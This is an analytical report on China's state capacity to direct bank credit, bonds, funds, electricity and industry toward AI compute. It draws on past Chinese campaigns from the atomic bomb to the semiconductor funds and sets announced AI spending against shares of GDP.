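# China's state capacity to mobilize compute, power and industry for an AI race

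## What mobilizing for AI would mean in China

China's capacity to mobilize for artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of its party-state, meaning the government and the ruling Communist Party, to direct money, electricity, factories and skilled people toward building and running AI systems. China and the United States are the two main competitors in AI, and the party-state has more control over its economy than any American president has in peacetime. It controls the largest banks, appoints provincial leaders, and owns the main grid and telecoms companies. The question is whether, if the competition grew urgent, Beijing could use this control to turn its economy toward AI faster and further than a market economy could.

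In the market economy, companies are already building fast without government orders. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX plan up to $828 billion of capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, servers and factories) in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Investors restrain this spending. Four of the five companies had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning they spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. On 30 October, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion of market value, partly because of the cost of the boom and partly because of a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. A state that controls its banks could in principle keep building after private investors became unwilling to fund more.

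### A yardstick in shares of GDP

The simplest measure of a country's effort is the share of its gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything it produces in a year) that it devotes to one objective. An effort below 1% of GDP a year is a large project, and one between 1% and 5% is a surge. Above 5%, the effort reaches near-wartime intensity, provided that the state also overrides ordinary commercial and civilian claims on credit, power and chips. These thresholds are round numbers chosen for convenience, not an official scale.

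China's GDP in 2025 was 140.19 trillion yuan, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). That is about $19.6 trillion at the year's average exchange rate of 7.1429 yuan to the dollar.

| Level of effort | Share of GDP per year | In yuan | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large project | below 1% | below 1.4 trillion | below $196 billion |
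| Surge | 1% to 5% | 1.4 to 7.0 trillion | $196 to $981 billion |
| Near-wartime intensity | above 5% | above 7.0 trillion | above $981 billion |

The yuan column is more reliable than the dollar column because the yuan has since strengthened. Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026) puts output for January to September at 107.11 trillion yuan, or $15.94 trillion, which implies about 6.72 yuan to the dollar. At that rate, the two thresholds rise to about $209 billion and $1.04 trillion. Neither conversion allows for differences in prices. A yuan buys more building labour in China than its dollar equivalent would in Texas, but it doesn't buy more imported machinery.

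The United States spent more than 40% of its GDP on national defence in 1943 and 1944, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020). The Apollo programme peaked at 0.4% of GDP, based on figures in the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The floor for near-wartime intensity is therefore about an eighth of the US defence share in those war years and more than twelve times Apollo's peak.

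AI investment in the United States is surging by two measures. The research firm TS Lombard expects the country to put about 2% of GDP into AI and data centres in 2026, as Roeloffs (2026) reported in *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, uses national accounts and finds that business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre shells was 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, against an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. Much of that earlier spending had nothing to do with AI, so the rise of 1.2 percentage points is probably a better guide to AI investment than the 2.5% total.

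A summary of Roeloffs's Forbes article, *U.S. AI Spending to Reach 2% of GDP*, puts Chinese data-centre spending at about 0.4% of GDP. This figure is second-hand and good only as an order of magnitude, but it would put China's current spending at about the share of GDP that the United States spent on Apollo. The $828 billion that five American companies plan to spend would equal about 4% of China's GDP, so China would have to come close to near-wartime intensity to match them dollar for dollar.

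### How an order travels through the party-state

Chinese officials speak of a whole-nation system (*juguo tizhi*) that concentrates state, company and research resources on one national goal. President Xi Jinping has revived this old idea to give the state a larger part in steering companies toward breakthroughs in fields such as AI, as the German research institute MERICS explains in *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*. In practice the system relies heavily on bargaining and incentives, although its name suggests a military chain of command.

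The Party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, begin by setting a goal, usually in broad terms. In August 2025 the State Council published an "AI Plus" plan with a target of 70% integration of AI into six key areas by 2027. In March 2026 the national legislature approved a five-year plan that mentions AI more than fifty times, according to *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* in American Affairs. Such targets convey urgency, but they are too general for a provincial governor to act on.

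The ministries turn national goals into projects that can be built. The most important of them in this work is the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency. Its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme, for example, names eight national computing hubs and ten clusters of data centres. It aims to send computing work from the crowded coast to inland provinces with cheap power and land. This is the most directive part of the system, since it assigns provinces different roles instead of letting them all compete for the same one. The industry ministry's plan for AI in factories is looser. It calls for a thousand industrial AI agents and five hundred demonstration projects. American Affairs treats these numbers as signals of priority, with the details left to local officials.

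State banks then lend in line with the announced priority. In January 2025, for example, the Bank of China announced plans for 1 trillion yuan of funding for AI, from chips to applications. Central investment funds also add capital, and a province that wants a share usually has to commit some of its own budget. This matching rule makes central money go further and gives local officials a stake, because they need results to justify the provincial funds they have spent.

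Local governments compete with one another to offer land and subsidies. Many cities now issue computing vouchers, which typically cover 30% to 60% of what an AI company pays to rent time in a data centre. A standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million. Cities can also use vouchers to promote Chinese equipment. Beijing's city government, for example, reimburses 40% of the cost of computing on Chinese equipment and 30% on foreign equipment.

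State-owned companies do much of the building and operating, but private firms also lead projects. Under the NDRC's draft plan for about 2 trillion yuan of data centres over five years, state firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the sites, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026). More than 30 cities were building or planning AI computing centres by March 2023, and MERICS found that private firms such as Alibaba and SenseTime were leading many of these projects.

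Career incentives link the steps in this sequence. Officials win promotion by delivering visible achievements in sectors the central government favours, within their own term of office. The system is therefore quick to produce anything an inspector can count. An official can easily show a superior a finished data centre, but getting it busy is harder to demonstrate and may take longer than the official's posting. This pattern led Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, to warn local governments in a Party journal against "blind and disorderly" construction.

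The Chinese state neither owns nor runs the companies that make the country's best-known AI models, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Officials influence them through subsidies, procurement, standards and the registration of algorithms, and recruit them for national tasks. In July 2023 the authorities picked six firms, among them Baidu, Huawei and Alibaba, to work on national standards for large language models under a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai. MERICS leaves open whether such firms would put competition aside and share computing resources with smaller ones, as Beijing would need them to do in a mobilization of near-wartime intensity. Ordering a private laboratory to hand its chips and best engineers to a rival would be a much larger step than telling China Telecom to build a data centre, which is routine, and it could damage the companies on which the effort depended.

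### From electricity to computing power

Compute, the computing power available to train and run AI models, requires electricity, data centres and AI chips, and a shortage of any one limits the total. Power stations and the grid deliver electricity to a data centre, a building that houses the servers containing the chips, along with the cooling and networks they need. Because of overheads, a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organization Epoch AI.

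An AI chip has two main parts. A processor does the calculating, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory placed beside the processor, feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. Chip designers such as Nvidia, the American market leader, usually rely on foundries, which manufacture processors to other firms' designs. The Strategist's *China's plan to scale its way to AI dominance* notes that Taiwan's TSMC produces more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Huawei's Ascend line is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips, and SMIC is China's leading foundry. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced chips and of the equipment for making them. Beijing can therefore command land, buildings, power lines and credit at home much more readily than processors and HBM.

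Chip counts are a poor measure of computing power because one model can be many times as powerful as another. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, a chip first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations per second that a chip can perform by the H100's figure. Google's TPUv7 scores about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The measure uses specifications on paper, and real performance can fall short for reasons such as slow memory or poor software. AI chips sold worldwide totaled more than 15 million H100e by early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. China has held a modest share of the world's capacity, with 15% of AI supercomputer performance in early 2025 in the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

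Chinese officials publish national totals in another unit, the EFLOPS, which is a billion billion calculations per second. A chip can generally do about twice as many calculations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so converting an EFLOPS total into H100e requires knowing which precision the officials assumed.

A country with its chips scattered across dozens of cities may serve plenty of users and still struggle to train a leading model. Training builds a model from data, and for the largest models it ties up a great many closely linked chips for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model for users, and many separate data centres can share that work. Zhang Yunquan, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, complained in 2024 that a "battle of a hundred models" had spread China's computing resources too thin, and he wanted the state to step in and coordinate.

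Mobilizing could mean reassigning existing chips as well as adding new ones. Berg and Ho's *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (2025) estimates that pooling American AI chips under one project would give the largest effort four to five times as much compute without adding any chips. There is no reason to expect the same multiple in China, where the stock mixes Nvidia chips with several domestic designs that do not easily work together.

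Berg and Ho projected that American spending on AI hardware would average about $230 billion a year, enough, with the chips already in place, to reach around 27 million H100e by the end of 2027. That annual sum is about 1.2% of China's GDP, near the bottom of the surge range. But the calculation depends on Nvidia selling the chips, which is doubtful for a Chinese buyer. Past a certain point, more spending would only raise the price of the chips that Chinese foundries could make or that buyers could obtain abroad.

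Berg and Ho's electricity estimate also depends on access to good chips. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10,200 watts, so a million H100s need nearly 1.3 gigawatts before cooling, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Berg and Ho estimate that all 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts, roughly a fifth as much per unit. They assume that hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year and that utilization, the share of capacity in use, averages 40%. A country confined to older manufacturing methods would miss some of those efficiency gains and need more power for the same compute.

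### Capacity, intent and result

Capacity is the credit, electricity, construction crews and chip factories that the party-state could commit if its leaders decided to. Intent is whether they would decide to, given their other economic goals. According to American Affairs, the central government is supporting several approaches to AI at once and has not settled on one, so nobody has yet seen it commit these resources to a single overriding AI goal. Result is the compute that an effort would yield, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e) installed, powered and in use.

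China's leadership could have ample money and a firm will and still end up with half-empty data centres because it lacked chips. It could also have the means for a crash programme but prefer to spread cheaper AI through its factories. Public finance, power statistics and models of chip production are mainly evidence of capacity, while the leadership's plans and statements are evidence of intent. The best evidence of results comes from past industrial campaigns, the use of existing data centres, the effects of export controls and the accounts of AI companies.

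## Past Chinese state campaigns and what they achieved

Several times since the 1950s, China's leaders have concentrated money and people on one national goal, with results ranging from an atomic bomb to a famine. These campaigns are the closest precedents for a mobilization around AI, but they are weak evidence of how one would go. There are fewer than ten prominent cases, and people remember them because they went very well or very badly. China has also changed from a poor, rural country largely closed to trade in 1958 into the world's largest manufacturer. The older campaigns are therefore a better guide to how officials behave under pressure than to how much an effort would produce now.

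### The atomic bomb and the satellite

Mao Zedong decided in 1955 to build nuclear weapons, after American nuclear threats during the Korean War and the first Taiwan Strait crisis. China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, then launched a satellite in 1970. Chinese officials call the combined effort "Two Bombs, One Satellite". The first bomb cost about 10.7 billion yuan in 1957 prices, according to *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*. China's GDP in 1957 was about 107 billion yuan, so the programme cost roughly 1% of GDP a year for a decade, at the bottom of the surge range.

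The same essay credits Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the programme and left technical decisions to its scientists, with much of the success. Mao set a single ten-year deadline and did not demand constant leaps in output. Senior politicians such as Zhou Enlai partly shielded the work from Mao's political campaigns, but officials still branded 30% of Peking University's physics graduates as "rightists" and sent them to the countryside. By the 1960s, many people in the programme were starving.

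Foreign knowledge also helped China's nuclear weapons programme. From 1954 the Soviet Union helped China build a research reactor, look for uranium and train specialists, and in 1957 it began helping directly with weapons, according to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. The essay on the programme's efficiency argues that China did not depend on this aid, because it tested a bomb on schedule after Soviet advisers left. The test is good evidence that China could finish the programme alone, but weaker evidence that it could have started it alone. By 1965 about 550 foreign-trained physicists, chemists and metallurgists had also returned to China, 60% of them from the West, according to the CIA's *Cost of the Program*, a mid-1960s assessment.

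The CIA's analysts put total Chinese military spending at around 10% of national output, but they thought civilian industry's loss of talent mattered more than the money. Weapons work took engineers and materials that the chemical industry needed to make fertilizer. Two of the country's largest steel mills were crippled because nobody in China seemed able to design and make large precision rolling mills. The analysts concluded that China had enough skilled people to advance toward almost any narrow objective, but only by accepting very slow progress elsewhere.

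The programme still appeals to people who want more state direction of AI. MERICS reports that Zhang Yunquan, the computer scientist who complained that China's computing power was spread too thin, wants the state to form teams modelled on "Two Bombs, One Satellite". An important weakness of the comparison is that an AI developer has to catch competitors who are still improving. American scientists had proved in 1945 that a bomb would work, and China's first bomb, tested in 1964, was useful even though rivals had better ones.

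### Steel in 1958

The Great Leap Forward was Mao's attempt to industrialize a farming country within a few years. The steel quota for 1958 was 10.7 million tons, twice the output of 1957, according to MoMA's *The Great Leap Forward, China, 1958*. In April the government planned 13,000 small steelworks. Officials claimed 50,000 by the end of July and 350,000 by the middle of September. Nearly 100 million people smelted steel during the campaign, according to a teaching page from James Madison University.

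Wagner's *Background to the Great Leap Forward in Iron and Steel* argues that the campaign used four different technologies, which are confused in the usual story that peasants melted their pots in backyard furnaces and produced rubbish. Small modern steelworks and the larger traditional furnaces made usable iron. Very small furnaces did too in a few poor regions, because local people there had never stopped operating them. The massive failure was the improvised "furnaces of the masses", which Mao promoted in September 1958 and which lasted only a couple of months. Running a small furnace well took a long apprenticeship, and most of the new operators had none.

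Wagner relies on figures that Zhou Enlai gave in August 1959. China made 13.69 million tons of pig iron in 1958, including 9.5 million in modern plants and about 4 million in small furnaces. The total excludes another 4 to 5 million tons that was unsuitable for making steel. The figures come from a government with a reputation to protect, but they suggest that the campaign added some useful output, along with a similar quantity of iron fit only for simple tools.

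The damage to farming was far greater. Li and Yang, in *The Great Leap Forward*, attribute 61% of the fall in grain output to planners, who moved farm resources into industry and took too much grain from peasants. The famine that followed killed around 30 million people. The steel drive failed even though people in China had known how to smelt iron since ancient times. The government had just purged many of the engineers and economists who might have objected. Decades later, under very different policies, China came to produce more than half of the world's steel, as MacroPolo's *Leaping Backward and Reforming Forward* (2018) recounts.

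### The Third Front

In 1964 most Chinese industry was in fourteen large coastal cities, and Mao feared that American or Soviet bombers could destroy it in a few raids. He proposed building a second industrial base, the Third Front, in the mountains of the interior. His colleagues were still repairing the damage from the Great Leap Forward and gave the plan only partial support. According to Meyskens in *Mao's Third Front*, they gave it their full support in August 1964, when the Gulf of Tonkin incident drew the United States deeper into Vietnam. If that account is right, even Mao needed a foreign threat to get full backing for a crash programme.

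*Afterlives of the Third Front*, by Kendall and Meyskens, reports that the Third Front received nearly 40% of the national budget for capital construction from 1964 to 1980. It cites the economist Barry Naughton, whose estimate of the campaign's size is the standard one. The 40% is a share of state investment, so the campaign's share of GDP was much smaller. Meyskens's book puts the cost at 20.5 billion yuan, probably a slip for 205 billion, since he also says the campaign cost more than the first five-year plan and the Great Leap combined. Over the whole period, 205 billion yuan was a little under 5% of GDP.

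By that rough calculation, the Third Front averaged close to wartime intensity for about 15 years. The extra effort was smaller, because some of the money would have gone to the interior anyway. The provinces involved received up to 30% of national investment before and after the campaign and around 50% during it, according to *China's security fears and the Cold War economy* (Batson, 2020).

The state also relocated about 4 million urban workers and used 11 million rural residents for temporary construction work. Many of the best workers volunteered and took some of China's most sophisticated machinery with them, so the budget figures understate the campaign's cost.

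The returns were poor. An official review in 1984 judged only 48% of the projects successful. Naughton writes in *The "Third Front" after Sixty Years* that many plants produced nothing and that the base never gave China any concrete military benefit. Construction of the Chengdu–Kunming railway killed 2,100 workers, and engineers later abandoned about a quarter of the original line. Naughton's earlier study, *The Third Front*, concluded that the campaign did more far-reaching damage to China's development than the disruption of the Cultural Revolution.

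Some of the Third Front investment benefited local economies years later. Fan and Zou (2017), in *Industrialization from Scratch*, compared places within the region that received more or fewer plants because of their terrain and railways. Where Third Front plants employed an extra 1% of local workers in 1985, private manufacturers employed an extra 2.1% in 2004. But the region was much less productive than the rest of the country, so Fan and Zou think China as a whole probably lost. In July 2024 the party leadership promised to develop a "strategic hinterland" with backup plans for key industries, which some people call a new Third Front, according to the South China Morning Post.

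### Stimulus, railways and clean technology

When the global financial crisis hit Chinese exports in late 2008, the government announced 4 trillion yuan of spending through 2010. That was around 5% of GDP a year, but it was spread across railways, power grids, housing, earthquake repair and much else rather than focused on one objective. The central government supplied only 1.18 trillion yuan and left local governments and banks to find the rest. Banks made 9.6 trillion yuan of new loans in 2009, about twice the 2008 total, and the economy grew by more than 9%.

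The campaign was impressively fast, but local governments borrowed heavily for it through financing vehicles, which are companies they own that borrow to build public projects. State auditors counted 10.7 trillion yuan of local government debt at the end of 2010. Factories also expanded. By December 2009, China's planners were already alarmed by excess industrial capacity, according to Project Syndicate's *China’s Excess-Capacity Nightmare* (2009).

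High-speed rail is the best example of what a Chinese state campaign can build. The railway ministry licensed train designs from Japanese and European manufacturers from 2004, opened its first 350-kilometre-an-hour line in 2008, and used stimulus money to build faster. By the end of 2024 the network had about 48,000 kilometres of track, more than the rest of the world combined. Its problems have included a national railway debt of around 6 trillion yuan, lightly used lines in poorer provinces, and a collision near Wenzhou in 2011 that killed 40 people. A court gave the minister who had led the expansion a suspended death sentence for corruption.

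Solar panels, batteries and electric cars took longer and relied much more on private companies. Local governments offered cheap land and credit, and so many solar firms expanded that prices collapsed. Suntech, once the world's largest panel maker, put its main subsidiary into bankruptcy in 2013. The surviving firms came to dominate the industry, and by 2022 China had more than 80% of world capacity at every main stage of panel production. Early Chinese solar firms used a great deal of Western equipment, which they were free to buy, and Chinese suppliers later learned to make their own.

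The government began to subsidize electric cars in 2009. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimates that government support over the next fifteen years came to roughly $230 billion, which is about 0.1% of GDP a year. Nearly half of the new cars sold in China in 2024 were electric or plug-in hybrids. But in 2016 the finance ministry found that five manufacturers had cheated it of about 1 billion yuan in subsidies.

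### Covid-19

Reporting failed at the start of the campaign against Covid-19, when police in Wuhan reprimanded doctors who shared early warnings. After Beijing took charge in January 2020, builders put up a 1,000-bed hospital in about ten days. Lockdowns, mass testing and border controls kept the official death toll near 5,000 until late 2022, a result few other large countries came close to matching.

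The policy worked less well against the Omicron variant, which spread too easily to contain with lockdowns the country could sustain. The alternative was to protect people with vaccines. China had plenty of its own, made by an older method, but regulators approved no foreign mRNA vaccine for general use on the mainland. The state had been able to lock down Shanghai, but it did not manage the familiar task of vaccinating the elderly with a product it already had. In November 2022 only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster. The government dropped its controls abruptly the next month, and most outside estimates put the deaths that followed at 1 to 2 million.

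### The semiconductor funds

The chip campaign is the most relevant to AI. In 2014 the government set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, with about 139 billion yuan. A second fund of about 204 billion followed in 2019 and a third in 2024. The first two together were less than 0.1% of GDP a year, although local funds, tax breaks and bank loans added a good deal more. By that measure China had not yet mobilized for chips, so the disappointments of these years do not prove that a much larger effort would fail.

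China's chip campaigns fell short of the goals officials had set. The industrial plan *Made in China 2025* aimed for China to supply 70% of its own chips by 2025. In 2021 factories in China made about 17% of the chips the country used, according to the market research firm IC Insights, and foreign companies owned many of those factories. SMIC was making 7-nanometre processors for Huawei by 2023, about five years after TSMC began mass production at that level.

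The best-known failure is Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing, or HSMC, a foundry that a district government in Wuhan launched with private partners in 2017. The founders had no record in chipmaking. They promised a 128 billion yuan investment and chips close to the world's best, and they hired a famous former TSMC executive to run the company. The private partners, who held 90% of the shares, never paid in their capital. HSMC obtained an advanced lithography machine (the tool that prints circuits onto silicon), then pledged it to a bank as security for a loan. The district took over the unfinished site in 2020, and the company dismissed its staff the next year. Because HSMC was a local venture, it is better evidence about local governments than about the Big Fund's choice of companies.

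In 2022 anti-corruption investigators detained the national fund's chief, Ding Wenwu, and several managers of the firm that ran its investments. They also detained Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip conglomerate that the fund had backed and that had defaulted on its bonds in 2020. A court gave Zhao a suspended death sentence in 2025.

The fund also had a success with Yangtze Memory, a Wuhan company founded in 2016 that it backed early. By late 2022, the company was selling storage chips as advanced as those of its Korean and American rivals. It made them with imported equipment, and Washington cut off much of the supply soon afterward.

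### Known technology and moving frontiers

These campaigns suggest that the party-state gets strong results when the task is to make much more of something engineers already know how to make, such as railways, but weaker results when the best foreign producers keep improving and Chinese factories need foreign tools to follow them, as with advanced processors.

The age of a technology does not fully explain which campaigns succeeded. The 1958 steel campaign and many Third Front factories used familiar technology but failed because planners gave the work to the wrong people or put it in the wrong places. Battery and electric car technology was advancing, and Chinese firms are now responsible for much of the progress. Yangtze Memory also caught up in a field that was advancing quickly. In the modern successes, companies competed for demanding customers and could buy the foreign equipment they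 needed, which may explain the results better than the age of the technology does.

Guo and Xu (2026) argue in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* that party rule can mobilize resources for isolated triumphs, as the Soviet Union did with Sputnik, but cannot sustain the long series of innovations that an industrial revolution needs. The Soviet parallel is a weak basis for such a strong conclusion, because Soviet factories had captive customers, whereas Chinese car and battery makers have spent more than a decade improving their products under fierce competition at home and abroad.

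For AI, the rule suggests that China has the best prospects in power lines and data centres, which Chinese builders know well, and the worst in the chips that data centres use. AI models look more like electric cars because private firms make them and compete for users, but AI firms cannot freely buy the best hardware.

### How the failures happen

The worst waste begins when Beijing announces a target and local officials all pursue it at once, whether or not their areas have the skills or customers. Because their careers depend on meeting the target, they report good news, and the central government then plans its next step using numbers inflated by its own pressure. In the Great Leap Forward, according to the Association for Asian Studies, unrealistic goals led to widespread fraud and intimidation.

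Beijing tends to correct its campaigns late, because local officials gain little from being the first to admit a problem. It gave up on the improvised furnaces within months, but the famine lasted into the early 1960s. The official review of the Third Front came twenty years after the campaign began. Planners responded faster to problems in the chip industry. In October 2020, the NDRC publicly criticized inexperienced companies for rushing into the industry, but HSMC had already run out of money.

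The bomb programme mostly escaped this problem because it had one customer, provinces did not compete to build their own bombs, and nobody could fake a nuclear explosion. Demand is also a fairly reliable test of railways and electric cars, since passengers and buyers can stay away.

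## How much money the state can direct to AI

Chinese banks had 283.44 trillion yuan of loans outstanding at the end of September 2026, according to the Shanghai Securities News's *Central Bank Releases Third-Quarter Loan Report* (2026). That is about twice the country's annual GDP. The state controls the largest banks, so their lending is by far the biggest source of money it can direct to AI. The finance ministry, government investment funds and state-owned companies supply smaller amounts, often with money borrowed from the same banks.

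### Bank lending

The loan total grew by 4.8% over the year, or about 13 trillion yuan. An effort of near-wartime intensity, costing 7 trillion yuan a year, would absorb more than half of that increase. The official measure of all financing, which also includes bonds, grew by 7.1%, or roughly 31 trillion yuan, and the same effort would absorb a little under a quarter of that.

Banks have some room to lend to AI because other borrowers want less credit. Property loans fell by 5.2%, or about 2.7 trillion yuan. Loans for fixed assets, the kind that would pay for a data centre, grew by only 2.4%. Loans to small technology companies grew by 20.1%, but that category includes all technology, so it is a poor guide to AI lending.

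The Bank of China's AI programme totals 1 trillion yuan over five years, or an average of 200 billion yuan a year. The bank said that at least 300 billion yuan of the total would be shares and bonds instead of loans. It would presumably have provided some of this financing without the programme.

The People's Bank of China, the central bank, also steers lending through relending. A commercial bank makes an approved type of loan, and the central bank then lends it some or all of the money at a low rate. In January 2026 the central bank raised its quota for technology and equipment loans by 400 billion yuan to 1.2 trillion (The Standard, *China cuts rates signals more easing*). It has since added another 200 billion and now refinances each loan in full, up from 60% (People's Bank of China, *Monetary Policy Report*, third quarter 2026). BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging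 economies, estimated in January that the quotas for all targeted programmes came to about 15% of the central bank's assets.

Little of the technology relending can have reached AI companies. By the end of April, banks had lent about 1.5 trillion yuan under the scheme, and 1.3 trillion of that paid for equipment upgrades across thousands of industrial projects. Only 218.8 billion yuan went to technological innovation, according to Zhitongcaijing (2026), a financial news service. Under a smaller programme, the central bank shares the risk on bonds from technology companies and private firms. Science and Technology Daily's *Monetary Policies Back High-quality Economic Growth* (2026) gives its quota as 200 billion yuan.

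Policy banks, which exist to finance government priorities, could probably move faster. The central bank funds them through a credit line called pledged supplementary lending. Beijing used it in the 2010s to replace run-down urban housing, and the balance passed 3.5 trillion yuan in 2019. In 2026 the central bank cut the line's interest rate and opened it to the "Six Networks", a national programme for water, power, computing, telecoms, underground pipes and logistics. If policy banks borrowed as much for computing as they did for housing, they could pay for the NDRC's whole draft plan for data centres with 1.5 trillion yuan left over.

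### Bonds, funds and state companies

The central government can also borrow for AI directly. Its 2025 budget allowed for 1.3 trillion yuan of ultra-long special treasury bonds, which pay for favoured projects outside the ordinary deficit. These bonds also fund many things other than AI. For example, 300 billion yuan of the 2025 money subsidized people who traded in old cars and appliances.

Local governments could issue up to 4.4 trillion yuan of special bonds in 2025. These bonds finance projects that should earn enough to repay them, which can include data centres. But since late 2024 Beijing has reserved 800 billion yuan of each year's quota for replacing old, hidden debts, twice what the draft data-centre plan would cost each year.

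Government guidance funds use public money to attract investment from banks, state companies and private investors. Their headline sizes are unreliable. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021) found that funds with targets totalling 11 trillion yuan had raised only 4.76 trillion by early 2020. The research firm Zero2IPO put total targets at the end of 2024 at 12.84 trillion yuan and commitments at 7.7 trillion. Commitments are promises to pay when a fund's manager finds an investment, so the amount invested is lower still, and only part of that goes to AI.

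The third Big Fund for semiconductors has 344 billion yuan of registered capital and a 15-year life. The finance ministry holds about 17% of it, and the six largest state banks together hold about a third. A national AI fund followed in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan. The third Big Fund is one of its backers, so adding the two totals counts some of the money twice.

State telecoms companies have their own cash to spend on computing. China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom planned about 290 billion yuan of capital expenditure for 2025, roughly 9% less than they spent in 2024. They had built most of their 5G networks by then and could shift money to computing. China Mobile set aside 37.3 billion yuan for computing, a quarter of its capital budget. This money comes largely from phone and internet customers, so Beijing can redirect it without issuing a bond, although the companies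 have minority shareholders who expect dividends.

### The 2 trillion yuan plan

The largest reported commitment is the NDRC's draft plan for a national network of data centres. Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, published on 9 June 2026, put the cost at about 2 trillion yuan over five years. Connecting the network with the power grid could raise the total to at least 5 trillion yuan. State carriers would run most of the sites and link them into one network by 2028. Chinese suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80% of the technology, including the AI chips. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the plan was still in early discussions and its details could change.

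Officials had already projected the same sum, about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years, when they launched guidelines for data infrastructure in January 2025, as the consultancy Trivium China pointed out in *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026). The domestic quota and the financing were bigger news. According to Bloomberg's sources, most of the money would come from government bonds and state investment funds, supplemented by bank loans and private capital.

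Officials have since described the financing differently. On 18 June an NDRC spokeswoman, Li Chao, said market forces would play the decisive role in building the computing network, according to Cailian Press's *NDRC Responds on Large-Scale Computing Network Construction* (2026). On 31 July her colleague Jiang Yi gave an estimate of 4 trillion yuan in new direct investment in computing networks from 2026 to 2030, twice Bloomberg's figure, and said it would come mainly from enterprises. The estimate is a forecast rather than a budget. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) reported it as an expectation, and the Securities Times's *4 Trillion Yuan* (2026) attributes it to unnamed "relevant institutions".

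The two accounts may be closer than they seem. In Chinese official language, an enterprise can be state-owned, so China Mobile would count as an enterprise even if it built with borrowed public money. Bloomberg's figure also leaves out private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, while the 4 trillion yuan apparently includes them.

Beijing has adopted the idea of the network but does not appear to have published the plan on the terms Bloomberg reported. The *National Informatization Plan*, which a party commission issued in October 2026, endorses an integrated computing network, but the passage on computing in Yicai's report on it gives no budget and no quota for domestic chips. The central bank has opened its credit line to the Six Networks, which is firmer evidence of support because policy banks can use the credit line now.

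Officials are also trying to slow some of the spending. At the July briefing, Jiang warned against rushing to build computing networks. The five-year plan is meant to stop local officials from wasting capital on poorly considered data centres, as Schaefer notes in *Forum*, a discussion of the plan hosted by Stanford's DigiChina project.

Spread evenly over the plan's five years, 2 trillion yuan is 400 billion a year, which is about 0.3% of China's 2025 GDP, or $59 billion at the exchange rate Bloomberg used. That would be about 6% of worldwide capital expenditure on AI, which is approaching $1 trillion a year. China would have to spend three and a half times the plan's annual amount to reach the bottom of the surge range. A single year at near-wartime intensity would cost three and a half times the plan's entire five-year budget.

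The comparison is a little unfair to China because it sets one government programme against the spending of the whole industry, and because Chinese data centres cost less to build. But cheaper construction doesn't lower the price of chips and servers, which account for most of the cost of an AI data centre. Even the 4 trillion yuan estimate, about $118 billion a year, is only a seventh of what five American companies plan to spend in 2026.

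### Adding up the announcements

| Announcement | Total | Per year | Share of 2025 GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDRC draft data-centre plan | 2 trillion yuan over 5 years | 400 billion | 0.29% |
| Estimate for all computing networks | 4 trillion yuan over 5 years | 800 billion | 0.57% |
| Bank of China AI programme | 1 trillion yuan over 5 years | 200 billion | 0.14% |
| Third Big Fund | 344 billion yuan over 15 years | 23 billion | 0.02% |
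| Three telecoms carriers, all investment | 290 billion yuan in 2025 | 290 billion | 0.21% |

The rows in this table overlap. If the Bank of China lends to China Mobile for a data centre in the national network, the same yuan can appear in four of them. The yearly sums add up to 1.7 trillion yuan, or 1.2% of GDP, but the overlap makes that total meaningless, so it does not show that China is in the surge range.

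A more cautious sum adds the Bank of China programme and the Big Fund to the estimate for all computing networks, which probably includes the draft plan and the carriers' AI data centres. The total is about 0.7% of GDP a year, even assuming the three do not overlap. It leaves out local subsidies and includes some private money. Judging by the announcements so far, China is planning a large project but has not begun a surge.

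Actual spending could easily be lower than announced, as it was at HSMC, the failed Wuhan foundry. Officials can also reach an announced total by relabelling projects they had already planned. Finance figures rarely separate new money from old, and they cannot show how many of the resulting data centres are finished or used.

### What industrial policy already costs

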